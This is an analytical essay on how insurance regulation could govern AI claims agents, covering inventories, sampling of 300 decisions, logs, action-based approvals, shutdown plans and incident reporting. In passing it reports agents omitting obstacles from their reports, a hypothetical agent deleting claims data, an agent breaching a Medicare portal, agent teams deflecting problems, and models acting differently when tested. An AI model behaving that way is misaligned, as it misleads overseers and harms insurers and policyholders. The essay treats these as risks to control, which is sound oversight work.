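The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement has only one question about how far a system acts alone and whether its actions can be undone. It appears in the narrative format of Exhibit B, where an insurer explains how it assesses "autonomy, reversibility, and reporting impact risk". A state may instead use the checklist format, which has no such question. An insurer could then complete the checklist without explaining whether it can reverse any of its agent's actions.

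The other exhibits treat an agent as a kind of model. Exhibit A has one column for generative and agentic models, so a tool that drafts letters and an agent that pays claims are counted together. Exhibit C has entries for the model's name, version and limitations, including any "guardrails", but none for the tools the agent can use or the amounts it can spend. Exhibit D covers data used to develop a model, but an insurer that buys a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what data the vendor trained it on. For a claims agent, the files it can open while it works matter more than the training data.

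Version 5.0 lets a company tell the regulator that an answer should describe the whole system instead of the model. Answers about an agent should nearly always describe the whole system. Coverager suggests that insurers may need to list an agent's tools, the information it can access, its permissions, the actions it can take and any memory it carries between tasks. A state could add that list to Exhibit C.

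### Controls in layers

Imsirovic's presentation was for discussion and didn't change how AM Best rates insurers. It described controls that build on one another, so an agent needs every control in the table, while a pricing model needs only those in the first row.

| Type of AI | Main concerns | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | Accuracy, fairness, documentation, drift | Independent validation, and a list made in advance of changes that trigger a new one |
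| Generative | Confident errors, leaks of sensitive data, vendor updates | A record of the prompts, retesting after updates, closer review when the output matters more |
| Agentic | What the system can reach and do, and whether anyone can undo it | Tested permissions, approval that depends on the action, logs, a way to stop and return to a safe state |

Risk depends on more than the type of system. Imsirovic would also consider how important the decision is, how much the system does alone, whether the company can explain the result, how quickly the system can change and how far the insurer depends on a vendor. When Hershman asked how regulators should distinguish levels of governance, Imsirovic said that an agent processing narrowly defined endorsements (policy amendments such as a change of address) may need fairly light controls, while one that pays claims or automates underwriting needs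 much stricter ones.

That seems right, so a regulator should look beyond the number in Exhibit A's agentic column. This is difficult because most existing monitoring duties were written for the first row of the table.

### A claims agent's inventory and drift tests

A hypothetical car insurer uses an agent to handle 3,000 small claims a month, or about 100 a day. The insurer built the agent on a general-purpose model from an AI company. The agent reads the claim file, asks the customer for missing documents and pays claims of up to $1,000. It can't deny a claim, and it sends doubtful or larger ones to an adjuster.

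The duty to keep an inventory also applies to this agent, but the entry has to be longer. The agent's behaviour depends on the model and its version, and also on the prompt (the insurer's written instructions), the tools, the payment limit, the computing time allowed for each claim and the memory. If the agent keeps notes between claims, it might record that one garage's invoice was inflated and then treat claims from that garage's other customers as suspicious. Imsirovic also asked whether an insurer can correct or delete such a note when a policyholder requests it.

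Only some drift tests work for general-purpose agents. The population stability index still works on incoming claims, but the insurer has to compare them with claims from its pilot because it doesn't have the vendor's training data. The actual-to-expected ratio doesn't work for a claims agent, as it wouldn't have for nH Predict, because the agent sets the payment that would count as the actual result. The ratio is easier to use for an underwriting agent, which doesn't determine whether the drivers it accepts later have accidents.

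The insurer can replace the ratio by sending a random 5% of small claims to adjusters and comparing their results with the agent's. Adjusters would handle 150 of these claims in a month. If they and the agent each pay about 90% of claims, that is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points. A full year's claims would give the same chance of detecting a gap of two points. The comparison is slow, but it also keeps adjusters in practice for when the insurer has to switch the agent off.

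### Reviewing 300 decisions

A quicker check is to have experienced adjusters decide a random sample of claims afresh, without seeing the agent's answer. Of the monitoring duties, this one carries over best to general-purpose agents, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. The insurer should draw the sample from all claims opened, not only those paid, so that it can include claims that customers abandoned. The agent can't deny a claim, but it can ask for a third document, and some customers will then give up.

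The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the insurer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the insurer needs a sample of 299 decisions, all correct. It needs a larger sample if it wants to tolerate an error or rule out a lower error rate.

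| Error rate to rule out | Sample with no errors | Sample with one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The insurer has to choose its column in advance. If it plans a sample of 299 and extends it to 473 only after finding an error, the chance of passing an agent with a 1% error rate rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

At ten minutes a claim, 300 reviews take 50 hours, a small expense for a system that pays out perhaps $20 million a year. Finding no errors would not rule out an error rate just under 1%, which would still mean more than 300 wrong decisions a year. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss half, as experts given wrong computer advice often did in the experiments on automation bias, the insurer needs about 600 reviews.

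An insurer also learns little about small groups of claims from a sample with no errors. If 5% of claims include documents in a foreign language, about 15 of the 300 will have them. Even if the agent handles all 15 correctly, the insurer can rule out only error rates above 18%, so the agent could still be mishandling one such claim in six. An insurer worried about a particular group should sample it separately.

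### Logs that the agent doesn't write

Insurers already keep logs, and EU rules require them for high-risk systems. An agent needs a more detailed log because it takes several steps, and an early error can affect the payment. The log should record every file opened, message sent and payment requested, along with the versions of the model and prompt in use. In this invented example, the insurer's own software recorded the events.

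| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:02 | The agent opens the claim file. One of the six documents fails to load |
| 10:03 | It writes a summary: "File reviewed. Repair invoice $740" |
| 10:04 | It requests a payment of $740, and the payment software accepts the request |

The document that failed to load was a corrected invoice for $470. An adjuster who read only the summary would approve the payment, because the summary omits the failure.

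Current models make this kind of omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that adding instructions to OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. These were not insurance tasks, so insurers can't take an error rate from them, but the omissions are a reason to keep a log instead of relying on an agent's account of its own work, and to have reviewers open the original documents.

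Even a complete log has limits, because capable models can reason without writing down their steps and may behave differently when they detect a test.

### Stopping the agent

The duty to let people override a system carries over in principle, but the timing has to change. With a pricing model, an underwriter can correct a quote before the customer accepts it. An agent may have sent the money before anyone looks. If an adjuster has to approve every step, the insurer loses most of the benefit and the adjuster will soon approve by habit. Imsirovic's answer is to set the level of approval by the action, because looking up information is different from changing coverage or issuing a payment. The insurer in the example could use these rules:

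| Action | Approval |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a claim file | None |
| Asking the customer for a document | None for the first two requests, then an adjuster |
| Paying up to $1,000 | Automatic, but the software holds the money for a day and stops at $100,000 a day |
| Paying more, or changing bank details | An adjuster, beforehand |
| Deleting records | The agent has no permission |

The one-day hold lets staff who discover a fault and halt the agent cancel about 100 payments that would otherwise have left the bank. The daily limit caps the loss whatever the error rate.

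The last row covers a failure that sampling can't rule out. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance division contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, which staff can correct, with an agent that tries to be helpful by irreversibly deleting the company's claims data to free storage space. If the chance of that is one in 100,000 decisions, a review of 300 decisions would almost certainly miss it. Removing the agent's permission to delete records and keeping backups it can't reach would protect the data much better than sampling.

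An insurer also needs a plan for the claims that arrive after it stops the agent. Mary Block of Vermont's insurance department would treat this as part of disaster recovery, much like planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. If the agent handles 100 claims a day, the insurer needs adjusters who can take them over the next morning. If the insurer cut those jobs when it introduced the agent, managers will hesitate to stop it even when they should.

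Adding a second agent to check the first may not make an insurer's system safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. An insurer that uses separate agents to read, check and pay a claim should therefore explicitly assign responsibility for the whole claim and have human reviewers measure the team's errors. It should not assume that two agents with 1% error rates will both be wrong on only one claim in 10,000, particularly if they run on the same model.

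### Reporting incidents

Reporting duties mostly don't apply to an agent that handles claims, because the NAIC bulletin has none and those in the EU AI Act don't cover this use. An agent that underwrites life or health insurance would be subject to the Act's reporting deadlines from December 2027. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may still require a report.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach with minor effects can still be unacceptable because it may expose a permission that would allow a serious one, and the portal's owner can't fix this until it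 learns of the breach.

For agents, the definition of an incident needs to change more than the reporting deadline does. Under the EU Act, a serious incident involves harm or a breach of fundamental rights. If an agent tries to pay $9,000 on a $900 claim and only a software limit stops it, nobody is harmed, but the agent has still attempted an action outside its authority, and the next attempt may meet a weaker control. The insurer should record every blocked attempt and report repeated ones. It also has to read its logs often, because a deadline that runs from awareness doesn't start until someone notices the incident.

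### When the agent changes

The review of 300 decisions provides evidence about the agent that made them. Evidence about a pricing GLM stays valid until someone refits the model or the world changes. An insurer may change its agent every few weeks, and each change weakens the evidence in a different way.

| Change | What the earlier 300 reviews are still worth |
| --- | --- |
| Payment limit rises from $1,000 to $5,000 | Nothing for claims above $1,000, because the sample contains none |
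| New tool to update bank details | Nothing on when the agent will use the tool, or whether a fraudster could trick it into doing so |
| Prompt tells the agent to request fewer documents | Much for complete files, little for incomplete ones |
| New model version | Uncertain for every kind of claim, since any decision might change |

A system can also become more capable while its model stays the same. Imsirovic described a UK AI Security Institute test of multistep cyberattacks in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text) improved performance by 59% without retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. An insurer that gives its claims agent more time per claim should therefore record the change, even though no version number changes.

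The simplest rule is to repeat the full set of reviews after every change. With 26 changes a year, that means 7,800 reviews and 1,300 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. A large insurer could pay for this work, but a small one might change its agent less often or skip the reviews.

Comparing versions on stored claims takes much less reviewer time. The insurer runs the new version on the same 300 claims, in a copy of the system that can't send money. If reviewers have already confirmed every earlier decision, the new version can only be wrong where its decision differs, so they check only those claims. Checking 12 takes two hours. The method works only if the stored claims still resemble current ones and nobody has adjusted the prompt to do well on the stored claims.

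Testing a new version on stored claim files also can't properly test its correspondence with customers. If the new version asks for a photograph where the old one asked for an invoice, the file doesn't contain the customer's reply to the new request. To test correspondence, the insurer can let the new version handle a tenth of real claims at first. If it handles ten claims a day, a version that gets one in five wrong has about a 99% chance of making at least one error within two days. Ruling out a 1% error rate would take a month.

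All of this assumes that the insurer knows about the change. A vendor may update its model without warning unless the contract requires notice. In life or health underwriting, an insurer that substantially modifies the system could become its provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. The way a tool is used can also change while the software stays the same. Imsirovic described how a pilot succeeds, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that its procedures have not kept up. If adjusters begin sending the agent injury claims because it handled dented doors well, the inventory entry may still be accurate except for what the agent is used for.

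### Insurance rules as a template

Imsirovic told the regulators that the model bulletin and the supplement pilot provide a foundation for governing AI. Much of the claims-agent example supports his view. The insurer remains responsible for what the agent does, keeps a file on it, reviews a random sample of outcomes and authorizes someone to stop it. An examiner can check all of this by opening claim files, as they would for any other claims software.

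The opposing view is that such rules assume a fixed task and a stable model. US bank regulators seem to have had a similar concern when they left agentic AI out of their new guidance on model risk. The sampling calculation partly supports this view. Sampling works for the claims agent because "a small car claim" is a recognisable kind of case, and the insurer can collect 300 of them in three days. An office agent with 39 jobs, such as answering letters, updating policies and negotiating with garages, would need 300 reviews for each job, or about 12,000 in all. It would need them again after a change that affected every job. Some of these jobs may come up only ten times a year, and others have no written standard for a correct result.

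So the template is sound for an agent with a narrow task, provided the insurer collects new evidence for each change. It is much weaker for an agent that users can give any kind of work. The insurer then has to rely mostly on strict limits on permissions, because it can't test enough cases to know how often the agent goes wrong.

Block suggested another model when she compared overseeing an agent to supervising a nonhuman employee. Insurers have long supervised adjusters, whose payment limits can rise as managers see more of their work. The comparison is imperfect because every copy of an agent can start making the same mistake at once, while a careless adjuster affects only their own claims. But raising authority in steps would still suit agents well. Connecticut could add this to its proposal by requiring human approval for each new tool, payment limit or type of claim until a random sample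 of 300 decisions contains no errors.
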